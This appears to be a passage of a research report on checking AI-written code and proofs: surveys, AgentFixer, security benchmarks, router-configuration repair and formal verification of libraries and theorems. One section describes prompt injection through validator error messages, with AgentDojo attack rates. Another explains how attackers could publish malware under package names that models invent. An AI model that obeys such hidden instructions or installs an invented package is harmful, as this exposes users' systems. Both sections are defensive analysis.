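Newer company records tend to cover only the end of this process. AAIF's *Code is cheap, proof is the bottleneck* describes A Place for Mom, a company whose developers used coding agents to build a software platform from the start. Over ten months they produced 3,478 pull requests and merged 2,822, or 81%. A ten-stage review process with several AI agents helped them keep up that pace. These totals don't show how many drafts failed a build or test along the way, or how many merged changes later proved faulty. An 81% merge rate could come from good drafts, thorough repair before submission or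 lenient review.

### What engineers report about their reviews

Surveys can show how people review model outputs, but the companies that pay for them often sell checking tools. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a November 2026 survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. LeadDev, a publisher for software managers, ran the survey, and CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored it.

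In that survey, 82% said developers still review most or all AI-written code by hand before merging it. But 58% understand the intent of a change without understanding every detail, and 11% mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests, which adds little to what the validator already does. Nearly half (47%) said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that those same agents wrote, so the review may miss the same problems the agents missed when writing it.

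Only 22% of respondents said that their organisations track defects that reach users, while 30% said they track their AI tools' token use. Most organisations apparently don't count missed errors, which helps to explain why records from practice so rarely include them.

Sonar, which sells code-checking software, surveyed more than 1,100 developers and found that 96% do not fully trust AI-written code, but only 48% always verify it before committing it. In *AI is writing your code faster than anyone can check it*, by Sauce Labs, which sells software testing, 53% of respondents said their teams had at least sometimes released software with known, unresolved problems. *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code* (Cawley, 2026) reports another survey from November 2026, whose conclusion was that verification had not kept pace.

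Shipping AI-written code is not a fault in itself, since a team may have checked it well. A firm that sells code checking has an interest in finding that teams do too little of it, which can affect the questions it asks and the answers it publicises. The surveys are reasonable evidence that review is under strain, but they do not measure how many faults get through.

### AgentFixer: from error reports to better prompts

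An organisation can also use its validators' findings to improve its prompts, so that fewer outputs need repair. IBM researchers tried this on CUGA, a system in which several language-model agents together plan tasks, call other software and write code. Mulian, Galanti and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentFixer* that failures to parse a model's output account for nearly 38% of task failures in production, more than any other cause.

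Their framework has fifteen checks. Four follow fixed rules:

- one looks for strange characters
- one looks for excessive repetition
- one parses Python code
- one compares names and values in the output with those in the input, to detect anything altered, cut short or invented

A language model carries out the other eleven. Some check whether inputs and outputs follow the instructions, and one checks for mismatches between an agent's stated reasoning and its action. Others check the prompt before anything runs for contradictions, examples that don't match the instructions, and unusual situations the instructions don't cover.

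The researchers applied the checks to logs of 24 benchmark tasks, which three models had attempted in 1,940 calls. Many faults were in how the agents worked together. For example, one agent used the field name "applications" where another's instructions called for "available_apps". A planning agent's prompt relied on a summary of earlier observations that was sometimes missing from the agent's input. Nearly all the agents lacked instructions for cases such as empty input.

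The checks were very sensitive, with reported detection rates of 64% to 88%. According to the paper, many of the flagged issues, especially minor ones, cause no failure. The paper does not measure how many warnings were wrong, so the counts are more useful for deciding what to investigate than for estimating an error rate.

The team then revised the prompts. They corrected examples that contradicted the instructions, made the variable names consistent, tied the plans more closely to the required schema and added checks for omissions and hallucinations. They tested the revised prompts on 204 tasks from a different benchmark, in which agents operate a website for managing software projects.

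| Model | Solved in at least one of three tries, before | After all changes | Average success, before | After all changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47% | 52% | 41% | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 38% | 46% | 32% | 35% |
| Mistral Medium | 35% | 42% | 30% | 34% |

Every model improved by a few points. GPT-4o gained ten tasks and lost one, Llama gained twelve and lost four, and Mistral gained eight and lost two. By a simple sign test, which calculates how often coin flips would split this unevenly, only GPT-4o's result is clearly more than chance. Mistral's counts imply a net gain of about 3 percentage points, but the table lists 7, and the paper does not explain the difference.

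Testing on a second benchmark was a good choice because it shows that the changes helped beyond the tasks that inspired them. But there was no comparison group in which engineers revised prompts without the fifteen checks, so careful rewriting may have contributed as much to the gain as the diagnosis did.

### Security: code that works and is still unsafe

A program can compile and pass its tests but still have a security flaw. The flaw is often an omission, such as a missing check on untrusted input, and ordinary tests rarely catch it because they use the kind of input ordinary users send. For example, a program that unpacks uploaded archives may handle every normal archive correctly but let a malicious one write files outside the intended folder.

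Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) reports an average security pass rate of 56% across more than 100 models tested over the years, nearly the same as in the previous report. The latest round covered 11 new models and 80 tasks. GPT-5.5 did best with 68%. The firm's statement, *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), adds that almost all the programs were syntactically valid. Security pass rates ranged from 63% for Python to 30% for Java.

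Veracode sells security testing and tools that repair insecure code, and recommends them in its statement. It also tested models without the tools, safeguards or human review that would be used with them in practice, and its prompts did not mention security. The 56% figure therefore applies to a model's first draft under those conditions, not to the software companies release.

In academic measurements, the rate depends heavily on the tasks. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) took 150 known vulnerabilities from real projects, removed the code around each one and had six coding agents write it again. They made each vulnerability into three tasks, ranging from a single function to a whole section of a project. The instructions described what the software should do without mentioning security. Hidden tests checked whether the new code worked and whether a real attack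 succeeded.

The agents' code worked in 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks. It both worked and was secure in only 25.1% of tasks for the best agent, Claude Fable 5, and in 16.4% to 24.7% for the others. For every agent, at least 65% of the working programs were insecure. Letting an agent take more steps did not make its code safer. The agents almost never guarded against a weakness that depended on an unstated policy. Model reviewers had similar difficulty with unwritten conventions.

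These tasks are deliberately harder than average. Each centres on code where human programmers had already made a security mistake, and for most of the languages the researchers favoured complicated cases. Several of the researchers work for Alibaba, whose Qwen model was one of the six tested. Qwen was also used to help write the tests and instructions, but it ranked in the middle of the group.

In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, Al Mamun and Uddin (2026) tested language models on CWEval, a benchmark of 119 small tasks whose solutions average about ten lines. With plain prompts, 29.2% of the working programs from four downloadable models failed the security tests. With SecGent, the researchers' system, Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote code that was both working and secure 92.1% of the time.

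SecGent starts with a list of things that could go wrong, which an ordinary test suite lacks. It searches a public catalogue of software weaknesses for the ones most relevant to the task. A model uses these to write one functional test and one security test before any code exists, so the tests cannot repeat mistakes in the code. Another model call writes the program without seeing the tests. If a test fails, the system sends the findings back for repair and keeps the new version only if it does better on one test and no worse on the other.

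The second condition matters because a model can make code safer but stop it from doing its job. In one task, a program had to store user-supplied values for a web page's headers. The first version did not check for line breaks, so an attacker could add their own headers. When the model was given notes about security, it blocked the line breaks but also rejected ordinary lists of preferred languages. SecGent's version rejected only the line breaks. Repair raised the share of programs that passed both kinds of test by up to 6.7%, mainly by restoring functions that the first draft had broken.

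### Package names that a model invents

Security problems can also enter through the validator's own checks. Programs rely on packages, ready-made software that developers download from public registries. Models sometimes invent a plausible package name. A validator can catch the invented name by looking it up, provided the registry has no package with that name.

A validator that looks up package names in a registry can confirm that a package exists, but not that it is the package the task needs. Almost anyone can publish a package on many registries, so an attacker who notices a name that models often invent can publish harmful software under it. The lookup then succeeds, and the validator accepts the name.

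In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen and colleagues (2024) measured how often 16 models invented package names across 576,000 code samples. On average, the share of named packages that did not exist was at least 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for downloadable ones. When the researchers repeated prompts that had led to an invented name, 43% of the invented names came back in all ten repetitions, which makes them easier for an attacker to predict. The models are old, and newer ones may invent fewer names, but even a low rate matters when agents install packages without asking.

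The safest defence is to check that somebody has approved a package, not just that it exists. A company can keep a list of permitted packages and have the validator reject everything else, so that a person checks each new package's publisher, age and purpose. Recording the exact version and its hash prevents a later substitution. A waiting period for newly published packages gives others time to discover harmful ones, though it won't stop a patient attacker.

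### Instructions hidden in error messages

Repair prompts can also pass a stranger's instructions to the model. In the invented break-in procedure, the validator's message quoted the faulty value, "half an hour". If a stranger had supplied the source document, that value could have been an instruction to ignore the task and do something else. Test output, web pages and messages from other people's software can also contain such instructions. A model may follow them because it receives instructions and data as one stream of text and does not reliably distinguish between them. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

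*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti et al., 2024) is a benchmark where agents do office tasks, such as handling email, and some of the data they read contains hostile instructions. The attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents in less than 25% of cases, and adding a detector for suspicious text reduced this to 8%. These results are for 2024 models and data in general, and there appear to be no comparable rates for error messages in repair loops.

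A developer can reduce the risk by using fixed wording for the validator's messages that gives the location, the rule and the permitted values but not the rejected text. Repairs should be almost as good, since most of the gain in Ray and Goyal's text game came from the list of acceptable commands.

Hostile text may also be in the source document or the rejected artefact, so cleaning the message is not enough if the repair prompt includes either one. Limiting what the model can do if it follows hostile text is a more dependable protection. A model that only rewrites a record needs no passwords, network access or permission to install software. If an agent needs any of these, a program outside the model can block each action that is not on an approved list and refer it to a person.

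## Three cases followed from draft to acceptance

Company records give totals for many outputs but rarely show what happened to any one of them. A detailed case can show at which step each error was found and whether a program, a model or a person caught it, but not how often such errors occur or how many similar attempts failed. The three cases here all ended in acceptance, and people are probably more likely to publish cases that do.

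The cases differ in where the specification came from. An older file served as the specification for a router's configuration. Researchers built on existing tests to specify a set of security proofs. For a theorem in physics, somebody had to translate the question into a formal language, and outside experts then had to judge the translation.

### A router configuration in two languages

A router passes data between networks. Its configuration file determines which neighbouring routers it exchanges routes with, and which routes it accepts or announces. The router makers Cisco and Juniper use different languages for these files. In *What do LLMs need to Synthesize Correct Router Configurations?* (2023), Mondal, Tang and colleagues had GPT-4 translate a Cisco file into Juniper's language.

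Two validators checked the translation. Batfish checked for syntax errors first, because they can hide differences in behaviour. Campion then compared the behaviour of the two files and located any differences. A short script turned each finding into a repair prompt by filling in a template. The table paraphrases Mondal and colleagues' examples.

| Kind of finding | Content of the repair prompt |
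|---|---|
| Syntax error | The faulty line, `policy-options prefix-list our-networks 1.2.3.0/24-32` |
| Missing component | The original filters the routes that arrive from neighbour 2.3.4.5, but the translation has no such filter |
| Different value | The link Loopback0 has a cost of 1 in the original and 0 in the translation |
| Different behaviour | For the address block 1.2.3.0/25, the original accepts the route and the translation rejects it |

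The missing filter is an omission, which Campion could catch because it had the original file as a reference.

Mondal and colleagues list eight errors. GPT-4 fixed six of them after receiving generated prompts. The six included a missing network number, a missing or extra routing policy and two wrong link settings. The remaining two concerned which routes a policy applied to.

In one case, GPT-4 dropped part of a condition while translating a Cisco file for Juniper. The block 1.2.3.0/24 contains 256 addresses, and a router may also learn routes to smaller blocks inside it, such as 1.2.3.0/25. The Cisco file used "ge 24" to match the whole block and every smaller one. GPT-4 often left out "ge 24", so the translated list matched fewer routes. When a prompt pointed out the difference, GPT-4 sometimes wrote the range `1.2.3.0/24-32`, which is not valid in a Juniper list. This attempt to fix a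 semantic error produced the syntax error in the table. GPT-4 eventually found a correct translation after a further message about the syntax, but Mondal and colleagues still count this among the errors that generated prompts did not fix.

The other error involved BGP, the protocol that networks use to exchange information about which addresses they can reach. A router can pass routes learned in other ways into BGP. Cisco files control this with a separate set of rules, while Juniper files typically use the same policies that govern other incoming and outgoing routes. The translation passed on some routes that the original did not. GPT-4 usually changed nothing when a generated prompt gave Campion's description of the wrong behaviour, but it made the correction when a person who knew how the two languages differ asked it to add the condition "from bgp" to the policies.

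Some repairs also introduced new errors or brought back ones that GPT-4 had already fixed, so the file had to go back through Batfish after a semantic repair. Neither validator found any errors in the final version, but the researchers had compared only routing and forwarding. They left out other features, such as the servers that give a router the time, so a translation that dropped those servers would have passed.

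### Feedback about one router at a time

In their second task, Mondal and colleagues asked for configurations for a network of seven routers. A customer had to be able to exchange traffic with several internet providers without letting the providers reach each other through its network.

The researchers first gave GPT-4 this policy for the whole network. As feedback, GPT-4 received a counterexample, a packet of data that broke the policy, but it kept switching between wrong strategies. A packet's path depends on several routers, so the counterexample did not show which file or rule to change.

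They then divided the policy into instructions for individual routers. The central router had to label each route by the provider it came from and withhold labelled routes from the other providers. GPT-4 wrote each router's file from a separate prompt. The validator could now report, for example, that a particular rule let through routes labelled 100:1 that it should have blocked. Once the separate files had passed, Batfish simulated the whole network to confirm that the files together satisfied the original policy.

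Even a local counterexample was sometimes not enough. One rule had to block routes from any of four other providers, but GPT-4 combined the conditions wrongly:

```
Intended: block a route with label 2 or  label 3 or  label 4 or  label 5
Written:  block a route with label 2 and label 3 and label 4 and label 5
```

A route from one provider would normally have only one of these labels, so the rule as written would let it through. Batfish produced an example of such a route, but GPT-4 did not correct the rule until a person told it to put each condition in a separate block. GPT-4 also needed human help when it put commands in the wrong part of a file, because Batfish detected the error but its message was too vague for GPT-4 to act on.

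### Leverage as a measure of saved work

Mondal and colleagues measure the benefit of their validators as leverage:

```
leverage = automatic prompts / human prompts
```

The translation took about 20 automatic prompts and 2 human ones, so its leverage was 10. The seven-router task took 12 automatic prompts and 2 human ones, for a leverage of 6.

Automatic prompts that achieve nothing still raise leverage. If the translation had needed 40 automatic prompts because half of them were wasted, its leverage would have been 20, but the person would have done just as much work. A better model that needed four automatic prompts and the same two human ones would have a leverage of only 2. Mondal and colleagues acknowledge that leverage would fall as models improved. They also say they assume that a person would otherwise have had to make every automatic correction. In practice, an engineer might describe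 several faults in one message or edit the file directly.

The measure also leaves out preparation. The researchers had to write the message templates, divide the network's policy between routers and draft initial instructions to keep GPT-4 from making common mistakes. The ratio is also unstable because there were so few human prompts. A third prompt would have reduced the translation's leverage from 10 to less than 7.

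The researchers had no access to the GPT-4 API, so they simulated the automatic loop by pasting each generated prompt into ChatGPT by hand. "Automatic" here means that a script wrote the prompts. The case is good evidence about which kinds of feedback GPT-4 could use on two small tasks, but it does not measure how much working time a finished system would save.

### A request with two correct answers

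Some of the same researchers later studied a problem that better error messages cannot solve. *LLM-based Config Synthesis requires Disambiguation* (Mondal, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025) considers a user adding a rule to an existing list. A router reads the list from the top and applies the first rule that matches, so a new rule's effect can depend on its position.

In their example, the user wants to permit routes to the block 100.0.0.0/16 that have the label 300:3, and to set a value called the metric to 55. The existing list already refuses routes that have passed through certain networks. Some routes match both the new rule and the old refusal:

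```
Route: to 100.0.0.0/16, through network 32, with label 300:3

New rule at the top of the list:     permit, and set metric to 55
New rule at the bottom of the list:  refuse
```

A validator can confirm that the new rule does what the user asked, but it can't determine which of the two positions is right because the request doesn't include that information. The prototype, Clarify, uses Batfish to find a route that the two versions treat differently, then shows the user both results. The user chooses what should happen to that route, which is easier than working out how all the rules interact.

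If there are more than two possible positions, each answer can rule out about half of them. A rule that overlaps with 15 existing rules has 16 meaningfully different positions, so four questions are enough to choose one. The proposed method would work this way, but the prototype handled only the top and bottom of the list.

Before this, GPT-4 writes the new rule and a short formal summary of the request, the user checks the summary, and Batfish checks the rule against the summary. The user's check can catch a mistake that GPT-4 makes in both.

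Overlapping rules are common in real networks. In a large cloud provider's network, 69 of the 237 access lists examined had rules that conflicted for some traffic, and 48 of these had more than 20 such overlaps. On a university campus, 37.7% of 11,088 access lists had conflicts. Excluding pairs in which one rule's traffic falls entirely within the other's, as when a list permits one connection and then refuses everything else, lowers the share to about 18.6%.

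Mondal and colleagues used Clarify to build the configurations of three routers in an invented network, one rule at a time. GPT-4 wrote every rule correctly at the first attempt, and the user answered 17 questions about where the rules should go. There were no repair prompts, so the leverage would be zero, even though the validator checked every rule and the user's answers determined how the network behaved. The researchers call this a "toy demonstration", and it gives little evidence of how well real operators would answer such questions.

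### Security proofs for 123 libraries

A specification can also come from tests people have already written. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how, in October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for fuzz testing. A fuzz test feeds a program many generated inputs and checks for crashes. The inputs go through an entry point, a small program that takes a string of bytes and passes it to part of the library. Even a long fuzz test tries only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, since there are more than 10^240 inputs of just 100 bytes.

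A proof can cover all of them. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the property has roughly this form:

```
For every input smaller than 64 MB:
    the test program exits normally, with
    no crash,
    no memory-safety error, and
    no failed assertion
```

A memory-safety error occurs when a program uses memory it should not, for example by reading past the end of a list. Attackers can sometimes exploit such errors to steal data or take control of a program. An assertion is a check in the code that stops the program if a condition is false.

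The people who wrote the fuzz tests had already chosen which parts of each library to exercise. Anthropic and Theorem turned those tests into statements to prove, so they did not have to specify what each of the 123 libraries was supposed to do. Writing those specifications would have required knowledge of subjects ranging from file formats to network protocols.

The choice also limits what the proofs establish. An image library that turned every photograph into a blank square could satisfy the property, because it would exit normally without a memory error. The proofs cover 239 entry points, about two per library, and do not cover functions that none of these entry points reach. Anthropic also restricts the result to single-threaded programs, which run one sequence of instructions at a time. The result excludes errors that occur only when several threads interfere with each other, and inputs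 of 64 MB or more.

Each proof covers the compiled program, the machine instructions that the processor runs. If a proof covers only the source code, a compiler fault could still introduce an error, as Leip (2026) points out in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*. But the proof does not apply to a library compiled for another kind of processor, because the instructions are different. Claude's proofs are for RISC-V, a family of processor designs. Leip notes that x86, the design used in most desktop computers and servers, is much more common and harder to describe formally. Leip's team has published a machine-checked proof for an x86 program running on Linux.

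The proofs also rely on a formal description of the processor and Linux, so they may not apply to a real computer that behaves differently.

The work exposed bugs that had gone undetected for years. If some input can crash a program, the statement that it never crashes is false, so no sound checker would accept a proof of it. In some cases, Claude patched the library first and then proved the property for the patched version. The proof does not protect anyone who still runs the old version. It also does not rule out that the patch breaks some of the library's intended behavior, as some of the security repairs described earlier did.

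*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the total length in its title, while *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts it at a billion lines. No one could read either amount carefully, but if the proof checker is sound, reviewers can skip the proofs and concentrate on the much shorter statements of what Claude proved and on the description of the computer. Keles is optimistic about formal verification but warns that people use "formally verified" to mean many different things, and that verified systems can still have bugs.

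### A theorem about Yang–Mills theory

The statement to prove for the libraries was simple enough to explain in a few lines. But a statement about modern physics can depend on long chains of definitions, and a mistake in any of them can change the statement's meaning.

Yang–Mills theories describe forces between particles. Chen-Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down the first in 1954, and physicists use one to describe the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together. Physicists had made successful predictions with the quantum version for decades, but nobody had proved that it was mathematically well defined in four dimensions, three of space and one of time. 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026) describes this as a longstanding problem in mathematical physics. In October 2026, OpenAI announced an AI proof for the "pure" theory, which includes the carriers of the force but not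 the matter they act on. The related problem of proving that the theory has a "mass gap", a minimum energy above empty space, was still open in late November.

OpenAI gave the material, which included a proof in Lean, to a committee of five physicists and mathematicians led by David Gross. The committee reported on its work in a series of statements in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026). It distinguished the validity of the formal proof, "which a computer settles", from the harder question of whether the formal proof proves the theorem OpenAI had announced.

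| Question | Who or what checked it |
|---|---|
| Does each step of the formal proof follow from earlier ones? | Lean |
| Do the definitions match those that physicists and mathematicians normally use? | The committee |
| Does the formal version agree with the informal one? | The committee |
| Is the theory in the theorem really Yang–Mills theory? | The committee, with additional formal tests |
| Does the work credit the research it builds on? | The committee |

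The committee found that the theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory in the proof was Yang–Mills theory. For example, a theory in which particles never interact can also meet general requirements for a quantum theory.

As with the weak sorting specifications, the proof checker could not have detected this, so the committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them. Experts and a proof checker also worked well together in this case. The experts decided what a proof of existence had to include, and the computer could then check a very long argument against their requirements.

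### How hard it is to read a formal statement

The effort needed to check a statement varies enormously. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, starts with a very short example. Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers, and a careless version in Lean might be:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

This statement compiles but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A mathematician who knows Lean would notice the mistake quickly. Even if nobody did, every attempt to prove the statement would fail.

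The classification of finite simple groups is at the other extreme. This theorem lists all the basic building blocks of a large class of symmetries, and a company called Axiom announced a formal proof of it in 2026. A reader has to go through about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library of AI-written code just to understand the statement. Xena reports not having met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the part that defines the 26 exceptional "sporadic" groups.

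Xena considers the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If a wrong definition left one of the groups off the list, the theorem would be false and Lean should not accept a proof. But a definition that let extra groups onto the list could go unnoticed, because it would only weaken the theorem.

Sometimes the formal code does not state the main result. In October 2026 OpenAI also released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Xena counts 290 theorems with such code, and in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper presents a proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, though a reader who sees a successful Lean check alongside a paper could assume that the check confirms the paper's main result.

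The checker also has to run and be sound. Anthropic formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines. Xena describes an attempt to compile it that ran out of memory; compilation succeeded only on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, lent by Anthropic. Lean has also had a soundness bug, a fault that can let a checker accept an invalid proof. Xena recommends running a few tests before relying on Lean's verdict, especially when an AI wrote the code.

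### Missing credit for earlier work

Douglas and colleagues also found that OpenAI's submission did not properly credit the earlier work on which its construction rests. Proof checkers do not detect this kind of omission because they check whether each step follows from earlier steps, which does not depend on who developed the method.

A program could help a little by requiring a list of references and confirming that every entry exists. But a list that looks complete can still omit the most important paper, and a reviewer has to know the history of the problem or trace the argument back to its origins to notice. The committee had reviewed for fair attribution as well as correctness from the start.

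The committee held back OpenAI's material while it did this work, and some scientists objected. In early November, Douglas and colleagues had expected to finish checking the definitions within about a week. In their statement of 25 November, they argued that the weak theorem and the missing credit showed the value of a short, fixed delay, which would let a proof appear with an account of what it establishes. They also wrote that a group like theirs should not set such a policy for itself, and that they would not delay further releases unless physicists had first discussed the question openly. The same day, they released all of OpenAI's remaining material, marked each item as unassessed, and noted the problems they already knew about.
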